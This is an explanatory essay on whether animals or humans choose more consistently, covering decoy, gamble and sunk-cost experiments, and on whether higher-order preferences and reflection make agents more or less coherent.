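Another test of consistency is whether adding a bad option changes preferences between the good ones. For example, a man can't decide between a small flat near his office and a large flat far away. An agent shows him a third flat, also near his office but even smaller and in worse repair, and he now prefers the first. The third flat is a decoy, an option he would never choose but which makes another look better. A fixed utility function can't produce this effect, because it assigns each flat a number, and adding a third number doesn't change how the first two compare.

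Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether a decoy would change the choices of *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities and move when their nest is damaged. They offered colonies two nest sites that differed in several ways, so that neither was clearly better. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the 26 colonies divided about evenly between the two sites, with or without a decoy. With so few colonies, the experiment could have missed a small effect. If each colony chose once and half chose each site, the standard error of the share choosing either site would be about ten percentage points.

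In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011), a decoy changed the preferences of lone ants but not those of whole colonies. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* adds that lone ants also choose worse when they have too many options, while colonies don't.

Decoys affect lone ants but not colonies, probably because a colony can choose without any ant comparing the sites. A scout that finds a good site recruits others to it, and a better site gains recruits faster. Most ants visit only one site, so a decoy elsewhere can't affect how they judge it. An ant that has to choose alone visits several sites and compares them, which lets the decoy influence its choice.

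The dispute between the ant and the human therefore depends partly on whether the agent is a single ant or its colony. The ant in the dialogue is a single worker, and on this test single workers are inconsistent in the same way that people are. The colony is more consistent, but it isn't simpler than the ants in it. However, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that workers rarely decide anything in isolation from their colony, and that natural selection hasn't shaped them to do well alone.

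Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies outperformed lone ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but not when the difference was easy to see. Organisms much simpler than ants can also choose inconsistently. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes experiments in which a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no neurons, changed its preferences between foods when researchers added another option.

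### When hunger looks like inconsistency

Some apparent inconsistencies are changes in what an animal needs. Someone who prefers soup to cake before lunch and cake to soup afterwards hasn't contradicted herself, because she is no longer as hungry. Researchers can easily create such a change without noticing. They can tell people what each option contains, but an animal has to learn by trying the options. If the options are food, an animal that learns about a richer set eats more.

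In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) gave starlings a choice between a large amount of food after a long delay and a small amount after a short delay. One condition added a decoy with a fairly large amount and a long delay, and the other added a decoy with a small amount and a short delay. Birds trained with the first decoy got more food overall, so the two conditions differed in hunger as well as in the decoy.

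The team separated these two effects in three steps. First, they used no decoys but gave the birds extra food to imitate the difference in food that decoys would cause. Birds that had eaten less showed a stronger preference for the large, delayed reward, so hunger alone could change the choice. Then they trained six birds with decoys and did not correct for the difference in food. These birds' preferences shifted in the same direction, and some of their choices broke the rule that adding an option should never make an existing option more popular. Finally, they trained another six birds with the same decoys but gave them extra food to remove the difference in hunger, and the decoys had no detectable effect.

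With six birds in each group, the team could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. But they also compared each bird's choices with and without the decoy within one condition, where its food intake was the same, and found no violations even in the birds that hadn't received extra food, which supports their explanation.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain some earlier results. In one experiment, grey jays chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three raisins further in, where getting them probably seemed riskier. How often the jays chose the three raisins depended on their earlier experience, which other researchers took as a sign of irrational comparison. But the jays that chose the three raisins more often had collected only about 25 raisins beforehand, while the others had collected about 62. With a smaller store, they may have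 had more to gain from a risk. The team doesn't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals, and hunger can't easily explain the worms' cycle, which depended on which smells were present.

### Monkeys and people choosing between gambles

When outcomes are uncertain, a consistent agent also has to combine how much it wants each outcome with how likely that outcome is. One requirement is continuity. If a monkey prefers a lot of juice to a little, and a little to none, there should be odds at which it is indifferent between a little juice for certain and a gamble between a lot and none. A monkey that always chose the largest possible prize, whatever the odds, would violate continuity. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that all four of their rhesus monkeys satisfied it.

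People often violate a stricter requirement, the independence axiom. If you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after you mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and most took the certain 3,000. When they offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, most people chose the chance of 4,000. The second pair of gambles is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of winning nothing, so the axiom requires the same preference in both choices.

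The second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four. If u(3,000) is the utility of winning 3,000, and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four makes 0.25 × u(3,000) greater than 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. The popular choice is the 20% chance of 4,000, so no utility function fits both popular choices.

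Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, gave three rhesus monkeys choices of this kind, with fruit juice as the reward. The monkeys chose between 0.25 ml for certain and a gamble that might give them nothing, 0.25 ml or 0.5 ml. The team then changed both options in the same way and offered the new pair. Each monkey took 36 such tests many times.

A monkey's majority choice reversed in only 9 of the 108 tests (8%), less often than in people. But in 50 tests (46%), the proportion of choices changed by more than chance would explain. Not all of these shifts are real violations. When every chance of winning shrinks, the options become more alike, and a monkey that sometimes makes mistakes will choose less decisively even if its values are perfectly consistent. This problem doesn't affect the 54 tests in which the team moved the same amount of probability from 0.25 ml to nothing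 in both options, and the monkeys' preferences still shifted in 22 of them (41%).

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues report that these smaller shifts resemble those of humans in frequency and strength. They compared their monkeys' choices with the results of 39 human tests. Because the people and monkeys had faced different gambles, the team used the monkeys' choices to predict how the monkeys would have responded to the human gambles. The predicted shift had the same direction as the human one in 82% of cases, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common direction. The sizes of the shifts were moderately correlated (0.56). This is evidence of a similarity, but it depends on a statistical model of how monkeys would respond to gambles they never saw.

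Monkeys and humans may make these errors for the same reason. The monkeys' choices fit a model in which a monkey gives some probabilities more or less weight than they warrant, so moving from 10% to 20% may matter more or less to it than moving from 50% to 60%. An agent like this can have a perfectly consistent ranking of the outcomes themselves and still violate the independence axiom.

### Which people are more consistent

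People have also taken GARP tests, usually much harder than the worms'. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) gave 33 people 108 choices each while scanning their brains. For each choice, a person divided tokens between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would decide which one paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next, like the prices of apples and oranges.

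No participant fully obeyed GARP. The median participant had 59 violations, while the median simulated participant choosing at random had about 4,570. By Afriat's index, removing the contradictions would mean disregarding about 3.6% of the median participant's budget, compared with about 52% for the random choosers. Most participants had fairly stable preferences but applied them a little carelessly.

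Some of the carelessness may come from how the brain estimates value. In the scans, several brain regions that respond to how much a person values an option were more active during choices that contributed more to the person's inconsistency. The team concluded that the brain's estimates of value vary from moment to moment, as its estimates of brightness or distance do. If so, many small contradictions are noise, and a person can have them without having conflicting goals. Averaging over many people would remove much of this noise, which is another reason why the averaged choices of many worms can look more consistent than the choices of a single human.

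In 2014 Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published a larger study, in which more than a thousand Dutch adults made 25 choices like these on their home computers. On average, removing the contradictions in a person's choices would mean disregarding about 12% of their budget. Consistency was higher among younger people, more educated people and people with higher incomes. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15 to 19% more household wealth, and the link remained after the economists allowed for several other differences between people.

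A survey like this can't show that education makes people more consistent, because consistent people might stay in school longer. A later experiment in Malawi, reported in 2018 by Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues, including Choi, gives stronger evidence. Some girls at secondary schools were randomly assigned to receive a year of financial support for their education, which reduced absence and dropping out. Four years later, these girls made more consistent choices than those who had not received the support, and differences in measured cognitive skills did not fully account for this.

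Kurtz-David and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients with injuries to the middle of the frontal lobe broke GARP more often than other people, and in which violations increased with age. Among humans, then, better functioning and more schooling seem to go with more consistency.

### Sunk costs in people, rats and mice

Sunk costs are the one case where psychologists have argued directly that humans are less rational than other animals. A sunk cost is something an agent has already spent and can't get back. Suppose a woman feels ill on the evening of a concert. She would stay at home if her ticket had been free, but she goes because she paid £50 for it. Her ranking of going and staying at home then depends on money she can't get back whichever she chooses.

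In 1999 Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the evidence and concluded that there were no clear cases of the sunk cost fallacy in other animals. A parent bird may defend a large brood more fiercely than a small one, which can look like reluctance to waste past effort. But the bird also has a good reason to do this, because a large brood is likely to produce more surviving young. Arkes and Ayton also noted that young children seem less prone to the fallacy than adults. They attributed this to adults having learned a rule against waste and applying it where it doesn't belong. If they are right, the ability to follow abstract rules can make people less consistent.

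In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues challenged the contrast between species by giving mice, rats and people similar tasks. A mouse or rat had limited time to collect food from four sites. At each site, a tone indicated how long it would have to wait, and it could leave at any point during the wait. People did a similar task on a computer, waiting for short videos instead of food. In all three species, the longer an individual had already waited, the more likely it was to stay to the end, even when the remaining wait was the same. Time spent deciding whether to start waiting had no such effect.

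The result may not show a sunk cost effect in any of the three species. In 2022 Torben Ott and colleagues pointed out that a group of perfectly rational waiters could produce the same pattern. Suppose 50 eager mice and 50 half-hearted ones are waiting, and every five seconds 10% of the remaining eager mice and 50% of the remaining half-hearted ones give up. Then 30% of all the mice leave in the first five seconds, 24% of those remaining leave in the next five, and 19% in the five after that. The mice that have waited longer seem more committed only because more of the half-hearted ones have left. The same thing can happen with one mouse whose eagerness varies from one visit to the next. So it remains unclear whether humans share this error with mice.

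### Comparing results across species

These experiments can't be used to rank species by consistency, because they differ too much in how many chances they give a subject to contradict itself. The worms' seven price combinations make 21 pairs of choices that could conflict, while one person's 108 choices in the scanner make 5,778. The violation counts therefore don't show whether an average worm with no violations is more or less consistent than a person with 59.

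Animals and people also differ in how much training they get. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues gave their monkeys more than 10,000 practice trials before the main tests, and they think this practice may explain why outright reversals were rarer than in people, who often see each gamble only once. People with similar practice might make fewer reversals too. Animals' options also tend to be simpler. The mice compared amounts of water or chances of getting it, while Tversky's students had to weigh odds against prizes.

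A fairer comparison would give each species the same number of options, differing in the same number of ways, and enough practice for its choices to settle. It would test individuals more than once, keep hunger constant, and compare each result with random choice. Sweis and colleagues came closest to using the same task for different species, and found similar behaviour in mice, rats and people, whatever its cause. Nobody has run a comparable test on ants and humans.

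The human studies can't fill this gap, because a trend within species may reverse when species are compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dull ants contradict themselves in 4% of choices and clever ants in 2%, while dull humans do so in 12% and clever humans in 8%. In both species, the clever are more consistent than the dull, but every human is less consistent than every ant. The results from the Netherlands and Malawi are therefore equally compatible with Sohl-Dickstein's finding that cleverer species seem less coherent and with the opposite finding.

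## Whether reflecting on one's desires makes an agent less consistent

The people in these experiments ranked gambles, prizes and baskets of goods, but nobody asked them what they thought of their rankings. A person can disapprove of one of her preferences and wish she had a different one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) thought that this ability to examine one's own mind lets people supervise their desires and intervene when they don't like what they find. But he thought it also divides them inwardly, which makes it harder to act spontaneously and threatens their well-being.

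Someone who has desires about her desires has more desires that could conflict, so reflection might make her less consistent than an animal that simply wants things. But she can also notice a conflict and try to resolve it, which could make her more consistent.

### Four accounts of higher-order preference

Frankfurt's 1971 account, the best known, defines a person's will as the first-order desire that moves her to act, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a particular first-order desire. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* explains a second-order volition as wanting something to be your will.

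Frankfurt distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving felt like. The doctor wants to crave the drug, so he has a second-order desire. But he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, so this desire isn't a second-order volition.

Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton, and he thought all non-human animals and very young children are wantons. A wanton can reason about how to get what it wants, and its wants can conflict. *What is Peculiarly Characteristic of Humans* gives the example of a dog that wants a biscuit, doesn't want to come inside, and realises it must come inside to get it. On Frankfurt's view, the dog has no preference about which of these wants it acts on.

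He also compared three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. The wanton addict may feel pulled both ways but doesn't care which desire moves him. Only the unwilling addict is moved by a desire he would rather not be moved by. As Scanlon notes, Frankfurt focused in later articles on which higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly, which matters when those attitudes conflict.

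In 1977 the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that people can evaluate their desires in two ways. A diner who chooses between two cakes by asking which she would enjoy more is making a weak evaluation. If she refuses both because she thinks it degrading to let her appetite rule her, she is making a strong evaluation, which means judging the desire itself as base or noble, cowardly or brave. An addict who wants to lose his craving only because the drug is expensive has a second-order desire but hasn't made a strong evaluation.

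Taylor noticed that strong evaluation brings a kind of conflict that can't be resolved by acting on the desires at different times. A woman who wants both lunch and a swim at noon can put one of them off until two o'clock, but waiting doesn't help a soldier who wants to run away and also wants to be brave, because running away would be cowardly whenever he did it.

Economists often use a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks is right. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen called somebody who really had only one ranking for all these purposes a "rational fool". He proposed that people can also rank their possible rankings. Suppose a woman prefers beef to chicken and chicken to lentils, but thinks the reverse order would be morally best. She may also think that putting chicken first would be a small improvement on her current tastes. Unlike a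 single moral ideal, a ranking of rankings can record both judgments.

The number of such rankings grows quickly. Three dishes can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can themselves be ordered in 720 ways. Four dishes have 24 rankings, which can be ordered in about 620,000 billion billion ways. Nobody has a complete opinion on all of these, and Sen didn't require one.

*Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference more behaviourally, as preferring to behave as if one held it. By this definition, the woman could satisfy her higher-order preference by ordering lentils, even if she still liked beef more. If Frankfurt's unwilling addict also wants his craving to go away, he wants more than to behave as if he didn't have it.

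Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and decision theorist, proposed the simplest account of higher-order preferences in 1974. In his theory, preferences compare propositions, which are statements that could be true or false. "I smoke" and "I prefer smoking to not smoking" are both propositions, so a person can have preferences about both. A higher-order preference is then an ordinary preference about the person's own mind, so we can check whether it contradicts a first-order one.

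### Whether the smoker contradicts himself

Let S stand for smoking, ¬S for not smoking, and ≻ for "is preferred to". The smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke has two preferences:

- First-order: S ≻ ¬S
- Second-order: (¬S ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ ¬S)

A person can prefer S to ¬S and wish he preferred ¬S to S without contradicting himself, just as a short man can wish he were tall without being confused about his height. He would contradict himself if he held both preferences at once.

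A single utility function can even fit both preferences. Suppose the smoker finds it miserable to go without a cigarette while he craves one, but would be happiest if he neither smoked nor wanted to. His utilities might be:

| | He smokes | He doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking | 2 | 1 |
| He prefers not smoking | 0 | 4 |

As long as he prefers smoking, he does better to smoke, since smoking is worth 2 to him and not smoking is worth 1. Suppose he would smoke on 90% of days if he preferred smoking and on 5% of days if he didn't. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. The value of preferring to smoke is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and the value of preferring not to smoke is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. So he can smoke and wish he preferred not to without being inconsistent.

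This works only because his own desires affect how good each outcome is for him. Suppose smoking were worth 2 and not smoking 1 whatever he wanted. Preferring to smoke would then be worth 1.9, as before, but preferring not to smoke would be worth only 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05. He should then be glad he wants to smoke, because the desire makes him more likely to get the better outcome.

Many real smokers probably don't fit the table. A smoker may think that not smoking would be better for him even on a day when he craves a cigarette, because he cares more about his lungs than about a few hours of discomfort. If he smokes anyway, his actions and his judgement rank the two options differently, which is a real inconsistency. He and the consistent smoker might both say they wish they didn't want to smoke. To tell them apart, one could ask each whether he would rather go without cigarettes today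 if the craving stayed just as strong, and the consistent smoker would say no.

### Knowing that one is unsure

Many animals seem to keep track of how likely they are to be right, which can look like reflection on their own minds. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from several others. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials, the monkeys could decline the test before seeing it and get a less tasty pellet for certain. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't decline, and they declined more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture.

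Even ants may do something like this. In 2015 Tomer Czaczkes and Jürgen Heinze trained ants to find food in one place and then moved the food. On the way to the food, ants that were about to take a wrong turn laid less of the scent that guides their nestmates. Czaczkes and Heinze suggested that an ant may be able to gauge how reliable its memory is. A simpler explanation is that a weak memory causes both the wrong turn and the weak trail, with no separate process that checks the memory.

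Whichever explanation is right, none of this is a higher-order preference. The monkey wants a peanut and estimates its chance of getting one, but it shows no sign of wishing that it wanted something else. Rats and pigs can also learn to press a lever when they are anxious, and they do so for several different causes of anxiety, so they seem able to detect the anxiety itself. But an animal can detect its anxiety without having a view on whether it should be anxious.

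In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported that chimpanzees changed their minds about where food was when new evidence was stronger than the old, but not when it was weaker. Niederl recommends studying more generally how animals respond to higher-order reasons, which are reasons that bear on other reasons. For example, a chimpanzee that hears something rattle in a box has a reason to choose the box, and learning that a stone made the noise removes that reason. An animal that responds well to such reasons reflects on its evidence in some sense, but it could still be a wanton, because it might never evaluate its desires.

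If an animal gave something up to change what it wants, and the change didn't also get it more food or comfort, that would be good evidence of a higher-order preference. Such a test is hard to design for a creature that can't describe its wishes, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that all nonhuman animals are wantons.

### Why a simpler mind might be more consistent

Stanovich thought that reflection is one of the ways in which complex minds make humans less consistent than other animals. His 2013 argument runs roughly as follows:

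1. An agent whose preferences obey the axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity, behaves as if it were maximising utility.
2. Humans often break these axioms, while other animals largely obey them.
3. The axioms are easier to obey for a simpler mind, because humans also respond to context, to symbolic meaning and to their own evaluations of their desires.
4. So it is no paradox that the more intelligent species is the less consistent one.

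A commenter on *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals*, a forum post about the paper, summed it up by saying that humans break the axioms partly because they are rational, meaning that they break them by using abilities that are generally worth having.

The second premise is the weakest. Monkeys, bees and worms have each broken at least one axiom in experiments, and nobody has measured their consistency in a way that allows a fair comparison with people. The third premise could still be true, and its three parts work differently.

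Context matters because people distinguish between situations that look the same to a simpler creature. Stanovich's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a prize and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about her own share should accept anything above zero. As Zilhão explains, people tend to reject low offers because they consider them unfair, and most proposers expect this and offer a fair share.

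In 2007 Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello adapted the ultimatum game for chimpanzees. The proposer chose between two trays, each with a different split of ten raisins, and pulled one partway towards the cage. The responder could accept the offer by pulling the tray the rest of the way, or reject it by doing nothing. Proposers mostly made selfish offers, and responders accepted nearly every offer that gave them any raisins. The team concluded that chimpanzees are rational maximisers who are not sensitive to fairness.

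Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had already played a similar game with people in 2003. The proposer could always offer to keep eight points and give the responder two. The only thing that changed was the other offer the proposer could have made:

| What else the proposer could have offered (proposer/responder) | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| No real alternative (also 8/2) | 18% |
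| 10/0 | 9% |

The responder always chooses between two points and nothing, but people were about five times as likely to choose nothing when the proposer had turned down an even split as when the proposer's alternative was to keep everything. If only the points are recorded, people's preferences between two points and nothing will look inconsistent.

But a responder who cares about fairness can reject an unfair offer without being inconsistent, just as the guest can refuse the last apple. Caring about fairness as well as money does give the responder more to keep track of. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether unselfish choices follow a stable pattern. They asked people to divide tokens between themselves and a stranger many times, and varied how much each gift cost the giver. Almost everyone's choices fitted some utility function or came very close. The chimpanzee experiment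 therefore shows that chimpanzees care less than people do about fairness between players, not that they are more consistent.

Symbolic meaning has a similar effect. One cigarette does a smoker almost no harm, but he may refuse it at a party because accepting it would mean that he is still a smoker, and accept one from a dying friend because refusing would feel like a rejection. An observer who only counts cigarettes will find no pattern, but as with fairness, the choices may be consistent once the observer takes their meaning into account. Fairness and symbolic meaning explain why people seem inconsistent more easily than animals do. They also make mistakes more likely, because someone weighing price, taste, fairness and meaning can easily weigh them differently on different days.

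### How second-order conflict could unsettle first-order preferences

The third part of the premise is what Stanovich calls the strong evaluator struggle, after Taylor's term. *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces several pages of an earlier book in which he explains it. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals humans would have if they had thought longer.) He says a second-order preference can compete with the first-order one for control of what a person does. Trying to reconcile the two can unsettle the first-order preference, making it more sensitive to context and so more likely to break the axioms.

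For example, suppose a smoker can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing. In a pub he takes a cigarette over gum, because everyone around him is smoking. At his desk he takes gum over nothing. At home, where his daughter has just asked him to stop, he takes nothing over a cigarette. These choices form a cycle. A wanton smoker in the same three places might have taken the cigarette whenever he could, because his daughter's request wouldn't have made him think about what kind of person he wanted to be.

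Stanovich says this kind of mismatch is one reason humans are often less rational than bees by the standard of the axioms. Bees are a poor example, since honeybees' preferences among artificial flowers turned out to be intransitive.

He cites a 2009 study by Leonard Lee, On Amir and Dan Ariely as evidence that conflict unsettles preferences. In five experiments, people chose between pairs of products, and those who relied more on their emotional reactions made more consistent choices. This suggests that deliberation can make choices less consistent. But a shopper comparing the battery life of two cameras isn't evaluating her own desires, so the study is better evidence about deliberation in general than about second-order conflict.

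In a 1993 experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to analyse why they liked or disliked each of several posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. A few weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their posters than the others. Reflection seems to have led them to choose something that didn't match what they wanted in the long run, perhaps because the reasons that were easiest to put into words weren't the ones that mattered most to them.

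### Zilhão's reply and what it leaves standing

Zilhão replies that pursuing fitness doesn't reliably make animals economically consistent either. He sees Stanovich's argument as an example of the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases are alike in every respect but one and turn out differently, that one respect is the cause. Natural selection shaped both humans and other animals, so Stanovich takes the complexity of human minds to be the reason humans are less consistent. But if there was never a reliable link between fitness and consistency, human complexity can't be what broke it.

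Zilhão goes further and concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more rational than humans. That doesn't follow, because animals can sometimes be inconsistent and still be inconsistent less often than humans. Stanovich could give up the idea that animals are consistent by default and still claim that every extra layer of complexity makes inconsistency more likely.

He could also claim, more narrowly, that a conflict between first-order and second-order preferences is a kind of inconsistency that no wanton can have. A wanton has no second-order volitions, so its behaviour can't conflict with them. Zilhão's reply doesn't affect this claim, because it doesn't depend on natural selection or on how animals behave in experiments.

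The claim is true by definition, so it doesn't establish much. If an agent makes no judgements about its desires, the two can't conflict, but its desires can still conflict with each other. Suppose an unwilling addict and a wanton addict both throw the drug away every morning because it makes them ill and buy more every evening because they crave it. Their choices are equally inconsistent, but only the unwilling addict has an opinion about which desire should win. Whether this opinion makes him less coherent overall depends on whether we measure his choices alone or his choices together with his judgements.

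And as the smoker's table shows, a second-order preference can go against a first-order one without being inconsistent with it. So the narrower claim applies only to people whose judgement and behaviour rank the same two things in opposite ways. There must be many such people, but we would need evidence about behaviour, not just the definition of a wanton, to show that they choose less consistently than if they had never reflected.

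A 2006 experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right frontal lobe in people playing the ultimatum game. These players accepted more unfair offers than others did, though they still judged the offers to be unfair. They acted more like the chimpanzees and the selfish maximiser of simple economic models. But their judgement had less influence on what they did, so in Frankfurt's terms they were more divided.

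### Korsgaard on making oneself into one agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard agrees that reflection divides people, but she thinks it also forces them to unify themselves again. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that an animal's instincts determine how it responds to what it perceives, so its conduct is naturally unified. An ant that finds a crumb doesn't have to decide whether that is a good reason to carry it home. A human who notices a desire can always ask whether to act on it, so the desire alone no longer determines what she does.

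Her argument that this leads to unity has three steps. First, a person who has stepped back from a desire needs a reason to act on it or not. Second, a reason has to apply to similar cases too. If being tired is a good enough reason to skip today's run, it is also a good enough reason next Tuesday, unless something relevant is different. Third, if someone treated every decision as unique, their making a decision would be no different from their strongest desire winning, and they would be a series of impulses rather than an agent who has them. To act at all, a person therefore has to follow principles that hold from one occasion to the next.

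If Korsgaard is right, an ant gets its unity from its instincts, while a human has to create her own. This would explain why humans look less coherent than ants and why they work so hard at being coherent. A woman who thinks of herself as a doctor and a mother has principles for deciding which desires to ignore when a patient calls at midnight, and she can change those principles if they conflict.

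McDonald objects that this approach doesn't adequately explain how people can be responsible for immoral or imprudent actions. If acting means governing oneself by principles, then a smoker who breaks his own rule and lights a cigarette seems not to have fully acted, and it is hard to see why anyone should blame him. Similarly, if incoherent behaviour doesn't count as action, every agent is coherent by definition, and we learn nothing about how often real people behave coherently. Korsgaard can answer that action comes in degrees, so the smoker has acted, but badly. This is reasonable, but it means her argument describes a standard for people to meet and is not evidence that they meet it.

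A more damaging objection is that people may not understand their own minds well enough to correct them. Robinson-Green argues that much of what people find when they introspect is confabulation, or explanations they have sincerely made up. She thinks a person's dispositions to behave show the self more authentically, and other animals have such dispositions too. If she is right, someone can reflect carefully, endorse a neat set of principles, and go on behaving as before.

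In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2014, complicates the objection. When people saw the pairs of faces again, they were more likely to choose the face that a researcher's card trick had misled them into believing they chose the first time. So reflection can make people more consistent even when they reach false conclusions about themselves, because they adjust their later choices to fit those conclusions.

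### Grace on the incentive to remove conflicts

Grace's more practical reason to expect reflection to make agents coherent is that incoherence is wasteful. Her example is an automated assistant that buys a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes mornings and the classes it paid extra for.

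Some utility function fits this sequence, as one does for any behaviour. For example, the assistant may just like agreeing to things. Grace answers that coherence depends on an agent's preferences and not only on what it does. She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict, and they will probably drive off once they have settled it. Similarly, if the assistant really wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

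She expects an agent that reforms itself to end up much as it was, but with less conflict. Suppose a creature sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen. It will probably settle on a value in between, such as twelve, rather than adopt an unrelated goal. It will also get more of what it wants, because it will stop undoing its own work.

Reflection is only one way an agent could become more coherent. Grace adds that whatever produces an agent may have an incentive to make it more coherent, and that coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. An ant can't examine its habits, but if a habit wastes enough food, natural selection may remove it over many generations. Reflection can work faster, sometimes letting a human drop a wasteful habit in an afternoon.

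The main difficulty, which Grace acknowledges in a footnote, is that it isn't clear whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, or how it should do so. The cyclist can break her cycle by giving up any one of her three preferences among the bicycles. Depending on which she gives up, her favourite will be the red, blue or green bicycle. Losing money to the dealer gives her a reason to change something, but not a reason to choose one change over another, and each change goes against something she now prefers. She could also keep all three preferences and just stop trading with the dealer.

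Grace also admits that the incentive can't be very strong, since hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture haven't made humans coherent. She mentions the Allais paradox, the kind of reversal people showed with the 3,000 and 4,000 Israeli pounds. She suggests that looking incoherent may even have been useful, because hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested whether people repair inconsistencies in their choices when they notice them. They asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, then had them choose between gambles. When someone's choices broke an axiom she wanted to follow, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let her reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the axioms, and many revised their choices to fit. Those who did so used a higher-order preference, a preference about what their own preferences should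 be like, to make their first-order choices more consistent, which a wanton could not do because it has no higher-order preferences.

Reflection doesn't always make people's choices more consistent. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students choices like those in the Allais paradox, along with arguments for and against the independence axiom. Many of the students who had violated the axiom still did so after reading the arguments. Some of them may have misunderstood, but others seem to have considered the axiom and decided that certainty was worth a lower expected payoff. Economists would call their choices inconsistent, but these students saw no reason to change them.

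## When preferences about preferences conflict

The ant in the LessWrong dialogue claimed that a human has inconsistent goals and inconsistent meta-goals. The people who revised their gambles to fit axioms they wanted to follow are a counterexample, because each had a clear higher-order preference and acted on it. But higher-order preferences can conflict or be missing, and then it is less clear that reflection helps.

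### Three kinds of conflict

A higher-order preference can conflict with a first-order one. A teacher wants to snap at a pupil who has asked the same question four times, but she also wants to explain the answer again, and she wants her patience to win. Without this higher-order preference, she might be patient or sharp depending on how she had slept. Because she has it, she knows which desire to act on, and her conduct becomes more consistent if she succeeds. If she snaps as often as before, her conduct is no less consistent than it was, and the same is true of the unwilling addict.

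**Two higher-order preferences can conflict.** A student has planned to spend Saturday revising for an exam, but on Friday evening friends invite him to the seaside the next day. He would like to be more spontaneous, because he thinks he plans too much, but also more disciplined, because he thinks he gives up too easily. Being spontaneous means going to the seaside and being disciplined means revising, so he is as undecided about which desire to act on as he was about what to do. This is the situation the ant described. The two wishes could be compatible if he were spontaneous in the holidays and disciplined in term time, but he can't satisfy both this Saturday.

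**A missing higher-order preference.** A thought experiment from an online debate about whether humans are really agents describes a man who doesn't want to live past a hundred, but who wants, every year, to live until the next. If he always gets his yearly wish, he will never die. He has no settled view on which preference should govern his life, so anyone who controls which philosopher he meets first can determine his meta-preference. He will permanently decide to die at a hundred if that philosopher favours long-term preferences, or to go on living if the philosopher favours short-term ones.

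Some people in the debate denied that the man contradicts himself. He may expect to be ill at a hundred and would want to live longer if he expected to be healthy. Or he may want a limit now and correctly predict that he will want something else at 99. Even then, he has no view on whether his present or future wish should count, and a researcher who asks him may create the preference she is trying to discover.

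### The regress of higher-order preferences

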